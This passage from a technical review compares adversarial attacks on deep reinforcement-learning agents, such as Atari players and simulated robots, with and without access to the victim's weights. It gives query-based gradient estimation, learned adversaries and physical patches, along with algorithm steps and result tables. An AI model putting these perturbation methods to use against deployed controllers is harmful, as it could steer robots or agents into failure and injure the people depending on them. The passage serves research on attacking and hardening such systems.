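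Yamabe and colleagues call this the behaviour imitation attack (BIA) and test two levels of access. The attacker sees the victim's observations and actions in their "black-box" setting, but only the observations in their "no-box" setting. The name "no-box" is a little misleading, because the attacker still runs the victim throughout training and watches how the state changes, so it cannot prepare without the victim as Fan and colleagues' attacker can.

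They compared BIA with four other attacks on simulated robot arms. Two of these, PA-AD and SA-RL (from Zhang and colleagues), are learned adversaries given the reward function of the attacker's task. PA-AD also uses the victim's weights, but SA-RL does not. Targeted PGD uses the weights to push each action towards the one the attacker's ideal policy would take. The table shows averages over ten tasks, with 50 episodes per task and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on standardised states.

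| Attack | Victim's weights | Knowledge of the goal | Reward on the attacker's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | Yes | Ideal policy | 1,502 | 11% |
| PA-AD | Yes | Reward function | 2,363 | 39% |
| SA-RL | No | Reward function | 2,963 | 58% |
| BIA with actions | No | 20 demonstrations | 3,147 | 58% |
| BIA without actions | No | 20 demonstrations | 3,027 | 55% |
| Random noise | No | None | 972 | 2% |

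Twenty demonstrations were thus about as useful as the reward function, and seeing the victim's actions added little. Yamabe and colleagues say the actions added little because the simulator is deterministic, so changes in state largely reveal them. Four demonstrations worked nearly as well as 20, but one was clearly worse. These results are averages, and success varied widely between tasks. BIA made the arm close a drawer in every episode, but no attack ever made it open one.

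Neither white-box attack matched BIA. As with PA-AD on Pong, this suggests that the white-box attacks were weak rather than that access to the victim's weights is useless. Targeted PGD is an especially weak baseline because it treats each step separately and often cannot find a false state that produces the desired action.

The result was the opposite with images. Yamabe and colleagues deliberately trained mediocre victims in MiniGrid, a maze on a small grid. They had the attacker steer these victims to the goal more efficiently, so a successful attack raises the return.

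| Maze and input | No attack | PA-AD, with weights | SA-RL | BIA with actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, coordinates | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 16 × 16, coordinates | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 8 × 8, image | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 16 × 16, image | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

When the victim received coordinates, BIA did slightly better than PA-AD. When it received images, BIA achieved only 20% of PA-AD's increase in return on the small maze and 18% on the large one, and BIA's increase on the large maze is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. SA-RL, which knew the reward function, did little better, so relying on demonstrations was not the problem. An adversary that learns by trial and error has to choose a change for every pixel, which makes learning far harder, whereas PA-AD can use the victim's gradients to find which pixels to change. The budget was also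 smaller for images (3/255, compared with 0.3 for coordinates), but it was large enough for PA-AD to succeed.

The gap remained when Yamabe and colleagues trained image-based victims to resist attacks by making their actions less sensitive to small changes, especially early in an episode. PA-AD still raised the return from 0.43 to 0.58 on the small maze and from 0.44 to 0.63 on the large one. BIA lowered it to 0.29 and 0.39, which left the attacker further from its goal than if it had not attacked.

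## How close do queries come to having the gradients?

In MiniGrid, the attackers without gradients struggled with images. An attacker that can query the victim, however, can estimate the gradient. With enough queries, the estimate nearly matches the gradient a white-box attacker calculates from the weights. How much weaker the attack is than a white-box one depends on how many queries the attacker can make and what each one returns.

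### Two queries per input number

Let L be the attacker's loss and eᵢ a vector that is 1 at input i and 0 everywhere else. Raising input i by a small amount h gives

L(s + heᵢ) = L(s) + h·L′ + (h²/2)·L″ + (h³/6)·L‴ + …

where the primes are derivatives with respect to that input. Lowering the input by h reverses the signs of the L′ and L‴ terms. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels L(s) and L″, and dividing by 2h leaves the finite-difference estimate:

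[ L(s + heᵢ) − L(s − heᵢ) ] / 2h = L′ + (h²/6)·L‴ + …

Halving the step size h cuts the leading error to a quarter. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so small errors change the attack only at inputs whose derivative is close to zero, and those inputs contribute least to the attack.

Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per input. Xiao and colleagues give a total of 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries per image, but this covers only one 84 × 84 channel. Their Atari agents take four channels, which is why a full stack of Pong frames needs 56,448 queries. Their agent for TORCS, a driving simulator, takes twelve, which would need 169,344. The single-channel count is enough if the attacker perturbs only one channel, or shifts the same pixel in every channel at once. Shifting them together measures the sum of the channels' gradients, which is all the attacker needs to add the same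 pattern to every frame.

Estimating the gradient takes far fewer queries for robots that read sensors instead of images. The standard HalfCheetah and Hopper tasks have 17 and 11 inputs, so a full estimate takes 34 and 22 queries, respectively.

### Sampling only some of the pixels

To save queries on images, Xiao and colleagues assume that pixels with large gradients cluster together. Their adaptive sampling works as follows.

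1. Measure the gradient at k randomly chosen pixels.
2. Keep the pixels where its size is at least θ.
3. Measure the gradient at the neighbours of those pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

They prove that this finds large gradients more efficiently than random sampling if

p₁ < 1 − P

Here P is the share of all pixels with a gradient of at least θ, and p₁ is the chance that a pixel just above this threshold has a neighbour with a gradient below θ. If a tenth of all pixels have large gradients, the condition requires that more than a tenth of the neighbours of pixels just above the threshold also have large gradients. This is a mild requirement, but Xiao and colleagues illustrate clustering with the gradient of an image classifier, not of a policy.

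They also bound the error. If S of the d inputs have gradients of at least θ, and the method finds all of them, the errors add up to at most

S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ

The constant C limits the size of L‴/6, so the left-hand term is the measurement error. The right-hand term covers the small gradients that the attacker never measures and treats as zero. FGSM leaves those pixels unchanged, which for a linear victim weakens the attack by at most ε·(d − S)·θ. The bound assumes that the method finds every large gradient, but the method misses any cluster that none of the k starting pixels leads to.

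Another way to save queries is to change all the pixels at once in a random direction, measure the change in loss, and average over q such directions. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which applies this method to text-recognition software, reports that it takes 2q queries whatever the size of the image. But its accuracy does depend on the size. For a linear victim with 28,224 equally large weights, 400 queries would give a perturbation with about 7% of the white-box effect, compared with 0.6% for random signs.

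### Four kinds of attack on the same victims

Xiao and colleagues compared white-box, transfer, imitation and query attacks on the same victims at the same budgets. They attacked DQN agents for Pong, TORCS and the racing game Enduro, and DDPG agents for HalfCheetah and Hopper. DDPG is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The table shows returns from the later version of the paper, which omits the imitation attack. The last two columns give the retained share.

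| Victim | ε | No attack | White-box FGSM | Transfer | Finite differences | Share, transfer | Share, finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 11.9 | 93% | 99% |
| TORCS | 0.10 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Pong | 0.005 and 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | 100% | 95% |
| Enduro | 0.005 and 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 93% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 | 127% | 43% |
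| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 | 99% | 96% |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 | 98% | 98% |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 1,711 | 99% | 98% |

Finite differences nearly matched the white-box attack everywhere except on HalfCheetah at the smaller budget. Poor gradient estimates probably don't explain that exception, because 34 queries are enough to estimate the gradient for every input. The query attack pushes the victim towards the action its critic rates lowest, which may have been a worse goal than the white-box attack's. Chance may also have contributed, since Xiao and colleagues give no error bars and the whole-number returns for Pong and Enduro could come from single episodes.

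The paper describes the scores as covering the first 500 frames, but the unattacked scores for HalfCheetah and Hopper equal those agents' returns over 1,000 steps. The attacked scores probably cover 1,000 steps too. One ineffective attack on HalfCheetah left a score of 8,264, and if the attacked scores covered only 500 steps, the attacks on Hopper would have done no damage.

Transfer did so well on these victims that queries could add little. On Pong, transfer matched the white-box attack, whereas transferred FGSM retained only 2–4% of its damage in He and colleagues' experiments. Perturbation size doesn't explain the difference, because an ε of 0.005 on every input has an ℓ2 length of about 0.84, well below the 1.5 that He and colleagues allowed. A likelier reason is that their surrogates differed from the victims in both algorithm and architecture, while Xiao and colleagues' surrogates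 shared the victim's algorithm. Queries should help most against victims like He and colleagues', because a gradient measured through queries doesn't depend on a surrogate.

The imitation attack appears only in the earlier version of the paper, where Xiao and colleagues plot the returns without giving the numbers. On TORCS, imitation and finite differences both did more damage than transfer. Xiao and colleagues tested surrogates and copies with the victim's architecture and with a different one. Both kinds of copy beat both kinds of surrogate, so training on the victim's Q values helped more than matching its architecture. The two architectures differed only by one extra layer after identical image-processing layers, though.

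On TORCS at ε = 0.05, adaptive sampling took thousands of queries per image to match the transfer attack, which used none. It retained 62% of the white-box damage with ten rounds (about 1,230 queries per image), 85% with 20 rounds (2,040) and 93% with 40 rounds (3,510). The transfer attack also retained 93%. At ε = 0.10, adaptive sampling retained 97% with only ten rounds.

### Too many queries for one frame

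At 60 frames per second, 14,112 queries per frame would come to almost 850,000 per second, and even ten rounds of adaptive sampling would take about 74,000. A remote service is unlikely to answer that fast, and a robot would have moved before the attacker finished. Xiao and colleagues call finite differences "too slow" for real time. They suggest that an attacker might query a copy of the agent that its maker ships to customers, but even then the computation has to keep up with the game.

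Reusing a perturbation avoids most of this work. Kos and Song had already found that a white-box attacker in Pong could recompute its perturbation on every tenth frame, reuse it in between, and do as much damage as if it recomputed on every frame. Xiao and colleagues' attacker estimates the gradient on some early frames, averages the estimates, and adds the resulting perturbation to every later frame.

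The next table compares the options on TORCS at ε = 0.05. Each query total is Xiao and colleagues' count per image multiplied by the number of frames queried in a 500-frame drive.

| How the attacker estimates the gradient | Frames queried | Total queries | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | All 500 | 7,056,000 | 11.9 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | All 500 | 1,757,000 | 43.2 |
| Finite differences, reused | First 10 | 141,000 | 9.4 |
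| Finite differences, reused | First 60 | 847,000 | 27.4 |
| Finite differences, reused | 12 of the first 60 | 169,000 | 30.3 |
| Adaptive sampling, 100 rounds, reused | 12 of the first 60 | 71,000 | 28.7 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds, reused | 12 of the first 60 | 42,000 | 334.4 |

Reusing the estimate from ten frames took a fiftieth of the queries and did at least as much damage. The damage was also very close to that of the white-box version, in which reused perturbations computed from the weights left returns of 8.6 with ten frames and 22.6 with sixty. A reused random pattern did no damage, leaving a return of 582 or more.

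The lower rows use the 12 frames where the victim's Q values vary most between actions, so the choice of action matters. The 12 frames with the least variation gave a much weaker perturbation, which left the victim with a return of 302.5. Rough gradient estimates also weaken the attack more when the attacker reuses one perturbation across frames. Forty rounds of sampling were nearly enough when the attacker computed a fresh perturbation for each frame, but the attack failed when it reused one.

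Reuse was less reliable on the other victims. With 100 rounds of sampling on 12 frames, it retained 75% of the ordinary white-box attack's damage on Pong. The share retained rose from 39% at the smaller budget to 78% at the larger one on Enduro, and from zero to 93% on HalfCheetah. On Hopper it was at least 90% at both budgets. These shortfalls combine the effects of reuse and imperfect estimates.

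Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that an attacker of this kind has to freeze the game in every episode while it computes the perturbation. They instead compute one perturbation in advance that works in any episode. Adding it takes about 0.027 milliseconds per frame, and at ε = 0.01 it could remove an Atari agent's entire return. One version uses the same pattern for every frame in the stack, so the attacker never has to alter frames already in the victim's memory. Their attacker has the weights, but an attacker that can query a copy of the agent could estimate the same gradients offline.

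Xiao and colleagues tested a perturbation prepared in advance on a small wheeled robot that uses its camera to decide whether to drive forward or turn. They mounted a printed patch in front of the robot and varied the viewing angle. The patch computed from the weights succeeded at 55% of the angles, and the one computed from queries at 50%. With the patch off-centre, the rates were 33–48% using the weights and 29–38% using queries. These are success rates for attacks on the robot's choice of action, not measures of lost return.

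### What each query returns

The finite-difference formula needs an output that changes when a pixel changes slightly, as action probabilities and a DQN's Q values do. The attacker in *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) observes only the probabilities. In Breakout, it substantially lowered the scores of four policies by changing 0.01% of the input, or about three numbers in a standard stack of frames.

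A continuous action, such as a joint torque, also changes smoothly, so an attacker can estimate the policy's gradient from a robot's ordinary commands. To do this, the attacker has to pick a target action and measure how far each probe's action is from it. Measuring the distance from the usual action doesn't work, because raising and lowering an input by h moves the action about equally far in opposite directions, and the two distances cancel when subtracted. Xiao and colleagues use the action with the lowest Q value as the target, which for a DDPG victim requires the critic's output as well as the actor's. If the policy also adds randomness to its actions, the attacker has to repeat each query and average the answers. Halving h then quadruples the number of repeats needed for the same precision.

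Gradients are hardest to estimate when the victim returns only its chosen action from a short list. A small change to one pixel almost never changes "up" to "down", so nearly every finite difference is exactly zero. Against image classifiers that return only a label, attackers start with a large change that makes the label wrong, then shrink the change while keeping the label wrong. Xiao and colleagues' results do not show how well this would work on a game-playing agent, because their attacker sees a score for every action.

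If an attacker's queries pass through an 8-bit image format, the smallest possible probe is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is almost as large as the entire budget of 0.005 on Pong.

### Query attacks since 2025

In *SEBA*, Huang and colleagues adapt two query attacks from image classification and report returns and query counts for both. SimBA tries a random change in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and keeps whichever helps. Square does the same with square patches of the image. The victim agents control simulated bodies using images as input, and every attack has a budget of 8/255. MAD is the strongest white-box attack in the table below on all five tasks.

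| Task | No attack | White-box PGD | White-box MAD | SimBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per step | – | 20 | 11 | 400 | 202 |
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 52 | 183 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 69 | 752 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 39 | 33 | 258 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 3 | 871 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 652 |

SimBA's retained share relative to MAD is between 97% and 110%. As with PA-AD on Pong, the shares above 100% suggest that the white-box attack is weak. Huang and colleagues count 3 × 84 × 84 inputs, so a full finite-difference estimate would take 42,336 queries at two queries per input. SimBA used less than a hundredth as many, so an attacker evidently does not need the whole gradient to find a harmful perturbation.

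Results depend heavily on the search method. With half as many queries as SimBA, Square did 81% as much damage as MAD on Cheetah Run, but only 24% as much on Walker Walk and none on Reacher Hard. Both attacks query the victim hundreds of times per step, whereas Huang and colleagues' own method makes all of its 800,000 queries during training, as many as SimBA makes in 2,000 steps.

Robots that plan several actions at a time give the attacker fewer perturbations to compute. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacks world-action models, which are robot controllers that learn to predict future scenes as well as actions. The model outputs a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out part of it before looking again. The attacker observes only these actions and searches for a perturbation that changes them as much as possible. The attack lowered one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%.

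Perturbations that Li and colleagues optimised on a related model came within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of those optimised on the victim. For these controllers, an attacker could therefore send most of its queries to a related model instead of the victim.

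## Why do some attackers without the weights beat attackers who have them?

Black-box attacks sometimes do more damage than white-box attacks on the same victim at the same budget. SimBA did slightly more damage than MAD on three of five image-based tasks. In 7 of 15 tests, Fan and colleagues' demonstration-based attack beat attacks that used the victim's own critics. In *SEBA*, Huang and colleagues' black-box method lowered the returns of agents controlling simulated bodies further than any white-box attack they compared it with.

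Taken at face value, such results suggest that having the weights can leave an attacker worse off. That is impossible if the two attackers are otherwise equal, because an attacker with the weights can ignore them and run any black-box attack. Let B be the set of attacks possible without the weights and W the set possible with them, given the same budget, computing power and live episodes. W contains every attack in B, so the lowest return J that any attack in W can cause is no higher than the lowest that any attack in B can cause:

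min over W of J ≤ min over B of J

The best white-box attack available is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better in an experiment, and chance does not explain the result, the experiment did not test the best white-box attack available.

The argument fails if only the black-box attacker may run live episodes with the victim. The white-box attacker then can't use every attack available to the black-box attacker, so the black-box attacker may really be stronger. That advantage would come from the episodes, not from any drawback of having the weights.

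Chance explains some of the cases where an attack without the weights wins by a small margin. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated HalfCheetah robot, its return was 1,836 under MAD, which uses the weights, and 1,637 under an imitation attack, which does not. With 50 episodes of each, the standard error of the difference is about 170 points, so the 199-point difference could easily be chance. Their learned adversary, usually called SA-RL, also does not use the weights, but it reduced the return to −660, which is too far below the MAD result to be chance.

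SA-RL and MAD differ in method as well as in access to the weights. He et al. ran each of their attacks with and without the weights, and nearly all were weaker without them. Attackers without the weights beat attackers who have them by a large margin mostly when the two use different methods, and the most important difference is whether the attacker plans ahead.

### A harmless step towards a trap

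In this invented example, a delivery robot reaches a junction where it can take the main road, cross a bridge or go back to the depot. The main road and the bridge each involve one more decision, and the attacker has a large enough budget to force any action at either decision.

| Choice at the junction | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 5 |
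| Bridge | 9 | −20 |
| Back to the depot | 4 | 4 |

Without an attack, the robot takes the main road and earns 10 points. FGSM pushes it away from the main road without regard to what it does instead. An attack that uses the victim's critic does better because the critic contains the numbers in the middle column. This attack sends the robot back to the depot, which has the lowest value, and the robot earns 4 points.

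An attacker who plans ahead uses the right-hand column and sends the robot to the bridge. The robot loses only one point by going there, but the attacker can then make it swerve over the edge and lose another 29. Exact gradients would not help the critic attack here, because it already makes the robot take the action it targets, and a different action would do more damage overall.

The right-hand column comes from an equation that Zhang and colleagues derived in their earlier paper. If Ṽ(s) is the victim's expected future reward from state s under the strongest possible attack, then

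Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

where ŝ ranges over all observations within the budget. They proved that starting from any guess at Ṽ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the correct values. A critic attack in effect solves the same equation with the ordinary value V(s′) in place of Ṽ(s′). It chooses each perturbation as if it were the last.

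Like changing the policy as much as possible, three other common objectives can miss the strongest attack. Sun and colleagues proved this for making the victim's preferred action less likely, making its worst action more likely, and minimising the Q value. Making the worst action more likely can fail even when the victim makes only one decision. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 8 and 0 points, and the attacker can move 0.1 of probability to the worst one. Taking it from the best action lowers the victim's average score by 1 point, while taking it from the middle one lowers it by 0.8. Both changes make the worst action equally likely, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

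A planning attack can succeed even if the victim contains no neural network. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact policy for an agent on a small grid, where reaching the target earns +1 and stepping on a trap earns −1. The attacker could make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring cell. The strongest attack made the agent step on a trap repeatedly without ever reaching the target. It worked because the policy was a bad one to follow with slightly wrong information, a weakness that most gradient attacks are not designed to look for.

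### Training an adversary against the victim

To solve the equation directly, the attacker needs the victim's policy, the environment's dynamics and the rewards. SA-RL instead learns an approximate solution by trial and error, with the victim as part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the false observation ŝ, its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state follows the probabilities

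P̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · P(s′|s, a)

The adversary is a neural network, which Zhang and colleagues trained with PPO as follows.

1. The adversary receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The attacker clips s + Δ to the budget and passes the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
4. The attacker stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
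5. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts the adversary to collect more of its own reward, and the process repeats.

The attacker doesn't record the victim's actions, but the method requires a fixed victim that reacts only to its current observation. When Zhang and colleagues attacked victims with memory, they gave the adversary memory too.

They compared SA-RL with other attacks on ordinary PPO agents that control four simulated robots. The critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa use the victim's weights, while noise, the imitation attack and SA-RL do not. Each number is an average over 50 episodes.

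| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Imitation | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |

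SA-RL's retained share is between 144% and 211% when measured against MAD, but only 107% to 121% against Robust Sarsa. Like SA-RL, Robust Sarsa learns from live episodes and rewards, so much of SA-RL's apparent advantage over white-box attacks disappears when the white-box attacker can also learn this way.

The remaining difference is clearest on Ant and HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa made these robots stop moving, leaving them with a small positive return, whereas SA-RL made them run backwards and lose points. This fits the difference in planning. A critic trained on the undisturbed victim estimates returns as if the robot will recover after each bad action, so its estimates leave out what the attacker gains by keeping the robot moving the wrong way for a whole episode.

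On Walker2d, it is harder to tell whether SA-RL or Robust Sarsa is the stronger attack. SA-RL's lead of 250 points is about twice its standard error, but Zhang and colleagues reported the best of 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries and the best of only 30 Robust Sarsa critics. Having more attempts to choose from makes the best one look better, partly through luck.

The critic attack was poor throughout. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, random noise lowered the return at least as far.

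### What learning the attack costs

SA-RL makes up for not having the weights by training an adversary at length against the victim. Sun and colleagues trained each adversary for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, as long as the victims had trained. At that rate, a search over 100 to 200 adversaries takes 200 to 400 million steps. A physical robot making 100 decisions per second would need about five and a half hours to train one adversary and 23 to 46 days for the whole search, and it would fall often during training. In simulation, training one adversary for Walker2d or HalfCheetah took less than two hours on one graphics card. The attack is therefore easy for someone with a copy of the victim and a good simulator, but hardly practical for someone who can only interfere with the deployed robot.

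Attackers who don't search for good training settings can miss a victim's weakness. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for SA-RL on Walker2d, and only one brought the return down to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 that the robot earns without an attack. An attacker who tried only one combination would probably have concluded that this victim was robust.

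Even a thorough search can miss the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 victims, many of which they had trained to resist attacks, and Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL to five of them. One hardened Walker2d agent scored 3,239 under Robust Sarsa and 3,663 under SA-RL. Four of the five had trained against learned adversaries, which may have prepared them for SA-RL in particular. Some of the five differences are small enough to be due to chance.

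The order of the attacks reverses when the input is images. Sun and colleagues tested SA-RL on 13 Atari victims, and it did little or no more damage than noise in every case. FGSM, which uses the weights but does not plan, did more damage than SA-RL to all 13. The table shows five of the victims, with returns averaged over 1,000 episodes.

| Victim | ε | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | FGSM with weights |
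|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 53 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 | 3,820 |
| Breakout, A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 353 | 86 |
| RoadRunner, A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 36,550 | 9,198 |

As in the image-based mazes where BIA struggled, the adversary has to learn a change for every pixel. It receives only a single reward at each step, which may be zero for long stretches. The adversaries trained for 5 million frames against DQN victims and 10 million against A2C victims, roughly as long as the victims had trained, so longer training might have helped. *SEBA* shows that black-box attackers can learn effective perturbations for images, at least with a different design and larger budgets.

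Theory does not remove this difficulty. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a proof that an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, or learn one from a polynomial number of samples. But the polynomial depends on the size of the decision problem, and the number of possible Atari frames is astronomically large. (The attacker who plans with the victim's weights, as Sun and colleagues' PA-AD does, has a much smaller problem to solve.)

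### Planning with and without knowledge of the victim

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already treated the choice of perturbations as a separate decision problem. Their white-box attacker knows the victim's policy, the environment's dynamics and the rewards, so it can calculate the best attack without trial and error. Their black-box attacker knows none of these and learns from the states and rewards it observes. It doesn't need the victim's rewards if it has its own goal, such as steering the system into a particular set of bad states.

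The first comparison of attacks used a 6 × 6 grid, where the agent loses a point per step until it reaches one of two corners. The attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The optimal attack kept the agent from ever reaching either corner from most starting cells, while an attack modelled on that of Huang, Papernot and colleagues let it succeed from many more. Both attacks used the victim's policy, so the difference came from planning.

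For larger tasks, Russo and Proutiere trained their black-box adversary with DDPG. They compared it with the most effective gradient attack they had found, which pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest Q value. The table shows the average percentage loss of discounted return at ε = 0.05. DRQN is a version of DQN with memory.

| Task and victim | Gradient attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
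| MountainCar, DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| MountainCar, DRQN | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| CartPole, DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| CartPole, DRQN | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| Continuous MountainCar, DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, DDPG | No loss | 17.9% |

These figures are for the victim each adversary trained against. Russo and Proutiere also ran the adversaries against other victims and concluded that the attacks generalise well. That holds for CartPole, where the loss hardly changed. On MountainCar, the average loss across three DQN victims was only 28.5%, though this is still about twice the gradient attack's 14.5%.

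They then gave the learned adversary some knowledge of the victim's policy. The adversary's actions are perturbations, and DDPG explores by adding random noise to them. An attacker with the weights can sometimes replace part of this noise with the gradient that makes the victim's least likely action more likely, so the adversary tries promising perturbations sooner. On MountainCar, the victim's average return was as follows:

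| Attack | Victim's weights | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −103.4 |
| Gradient attack | Yes | −134.6 |
| Learned adversary | No | −163.2 |
| Learned adversary with gradient-guided exploration | Yes | −173.6 |

The black-box adversary did 192% as much damage as the gradient attack, but only 85% as much as the learned adversary that used the weights. Not having the weights is therefore a disadvantage when both attackers plan. The size of that disadvantage is uncertain, because Russo and Proutiere found that the improvement depended heavily on the training settings and they tested it on only one task.

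Seeing the victim's actions can help too. A false observation affects the environment only through the action it causes, so two perturbations that cause the same action are equally harmful. An attacker who records the actions can learn how harmful each one is and apply that estimate to every perturbation that causes the same action. This saves the most effort when there are few actions and many possible observations, as in Atari games.

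Knowledge of the task can also make it practical to learn an attack on images. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced each frame to the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the two paddles. At each step, their adversary could change one of these four numbers by one pixel, for instance by drawing a paddle slightly higher. After the adversary had trained for about 500 episodes, a DQN victim that had been winning with the maximum score was losing by almost the largest possible margin. This attack does not show that SA-RL could learn to perturb thousands of pixels, because the attacker had already worked out which features of the image matter. Its budget also isn't comparable with FGSM's, since moving a paddle changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged.

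No experiment can establish that an attack is the strongest possible, but Russo and Proutiere proved a limit on how much return any attack can take away:

2α/(1 − γ) · ( R + γ · max|V| )

Here α is the largest change the budget allows in the victim's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. R is the largest possible reward per step. The limit is too loose to be useful for ordinary victims. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, V lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200. The limit is 20,000α, which is below 200 only if no allowed perturbation can change the action probabilities by as much as 1%.

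### Victims trained to resist

Hardened victims can make gradient attacks look especially weak. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper, a Hopper agent trained with regularisation scored 3,704 without an attack, 3,698 under a critic attack and 3,443 under MAD, which suggests that it was nearly immune. Robust Sarsa reduced its score to 1,236. Zhang and colleagues point out that a critic attack fails if the critic's gradients are misleading, even when a very harmful perturbation lies within the budget. Planning can expose further weaknesses. An Ant agent trained against critic attacks scored 3,469 without an attack, 1,427 under MAD and 1,289 under Robust Sarsa, but −672 under SA-RL. With MAD as the white-box attack, SA-RL's retained share on this victim is 203%.

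## What do the weights add for an attacker that plans over whole episodes?

SA-RL beats most white-box attacks because it plans over whole episodes and they do not. To isolate the value of the weights, we need to compare it with a white-box attack that also plans. The main one is PA-AD, a learned adversary that Sun and colleagues designed to use the victim's gradients.

In one sense the weights can't make a planning attack any stronger. An observation attack is a rule h that replaces each true state s with a false observation h(s). The lowest return that any such rule can cause is

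min over h of J(π∘h), with ‖h(s) − s‖ ≤ ε for every s

This minimum depends on the victim, the environment and the budget, but not on what the attacker knows. An attacker without the weights could apply the same rule if it found it. The weights only make the rule easier to find, so they matter most when an attacker without them would run out of training time.

### Searching over actions instead of pixels

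A false observation does harm only through the action it causes, so PA-AD searches over changes to the victim's actions. Its "director", a neural network, learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's behaviour. Its "actor", an optimisation routine, then finds a perturbation to the observation that pushes the behaviour that way. This actor is unrelated to the actor in actor-critic methods. Each training step runs as follows.

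1. The director reads the true state s and outputs a direction d.
2. The actor uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that shifts the victim's action probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and the director learns from the result as SA-RL's adversary does.

If the victim draws its actions at random from its probabilities, the actor's problem is

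maximise ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ subject to π(ŝ) − π(s) pointing along d, and ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε

The entries of d add up to zero, because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director picks a target action, and the actor tries to make the victim rate that action highest. For robots, the director picks a target action, such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as the budget allows.

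This makes the search much smaller. In Pong, SA-RL must learn 28,224 numbers for every stack of frames, while the director chooses among six actions. The reduction is smaller for simulated robots, from 111 numbers to 8 for Ant, from 17 to 6 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and from 11 to 3 for Hopper.

The director also doesn't need to learn how far to shift the action probabilities, because Sun and colleagues proved that at least one optimal attack always shifts them as far as the budget allows in the chosen direction. Intuitively, if moving some probability from one action to another lowers the return, moving more lowers it further. PA-AD therefore starts training with an attack about as strong as MAD, while SA-RL starts with one about as strong as random noise.

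They also proved that the best possible director gives the best possible attack if the actor solves its problem exactly. In practice, the actor usually takes a single FGSM step. For victims with stochastic policies, it also solves a relaxed version of the problem, whose optimum may differ.

### With images, the weights decide whether the attack works

Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD and SA-RL for the same number of frames on each of their 13 Atari victims, seven of which appear in the table. The "gradient attack" column gives the result of the most damaging of three or four white-box attacks that do not plan.

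| Victim | ε | No attack | SA-RL | Gradient attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 20 | −14 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 94 | 52 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 43,615 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Alien, DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,693 | 775 | 256 |
| Tutankham, DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 202 | 26 | 0 |
| Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,661 | 940 | 507 |
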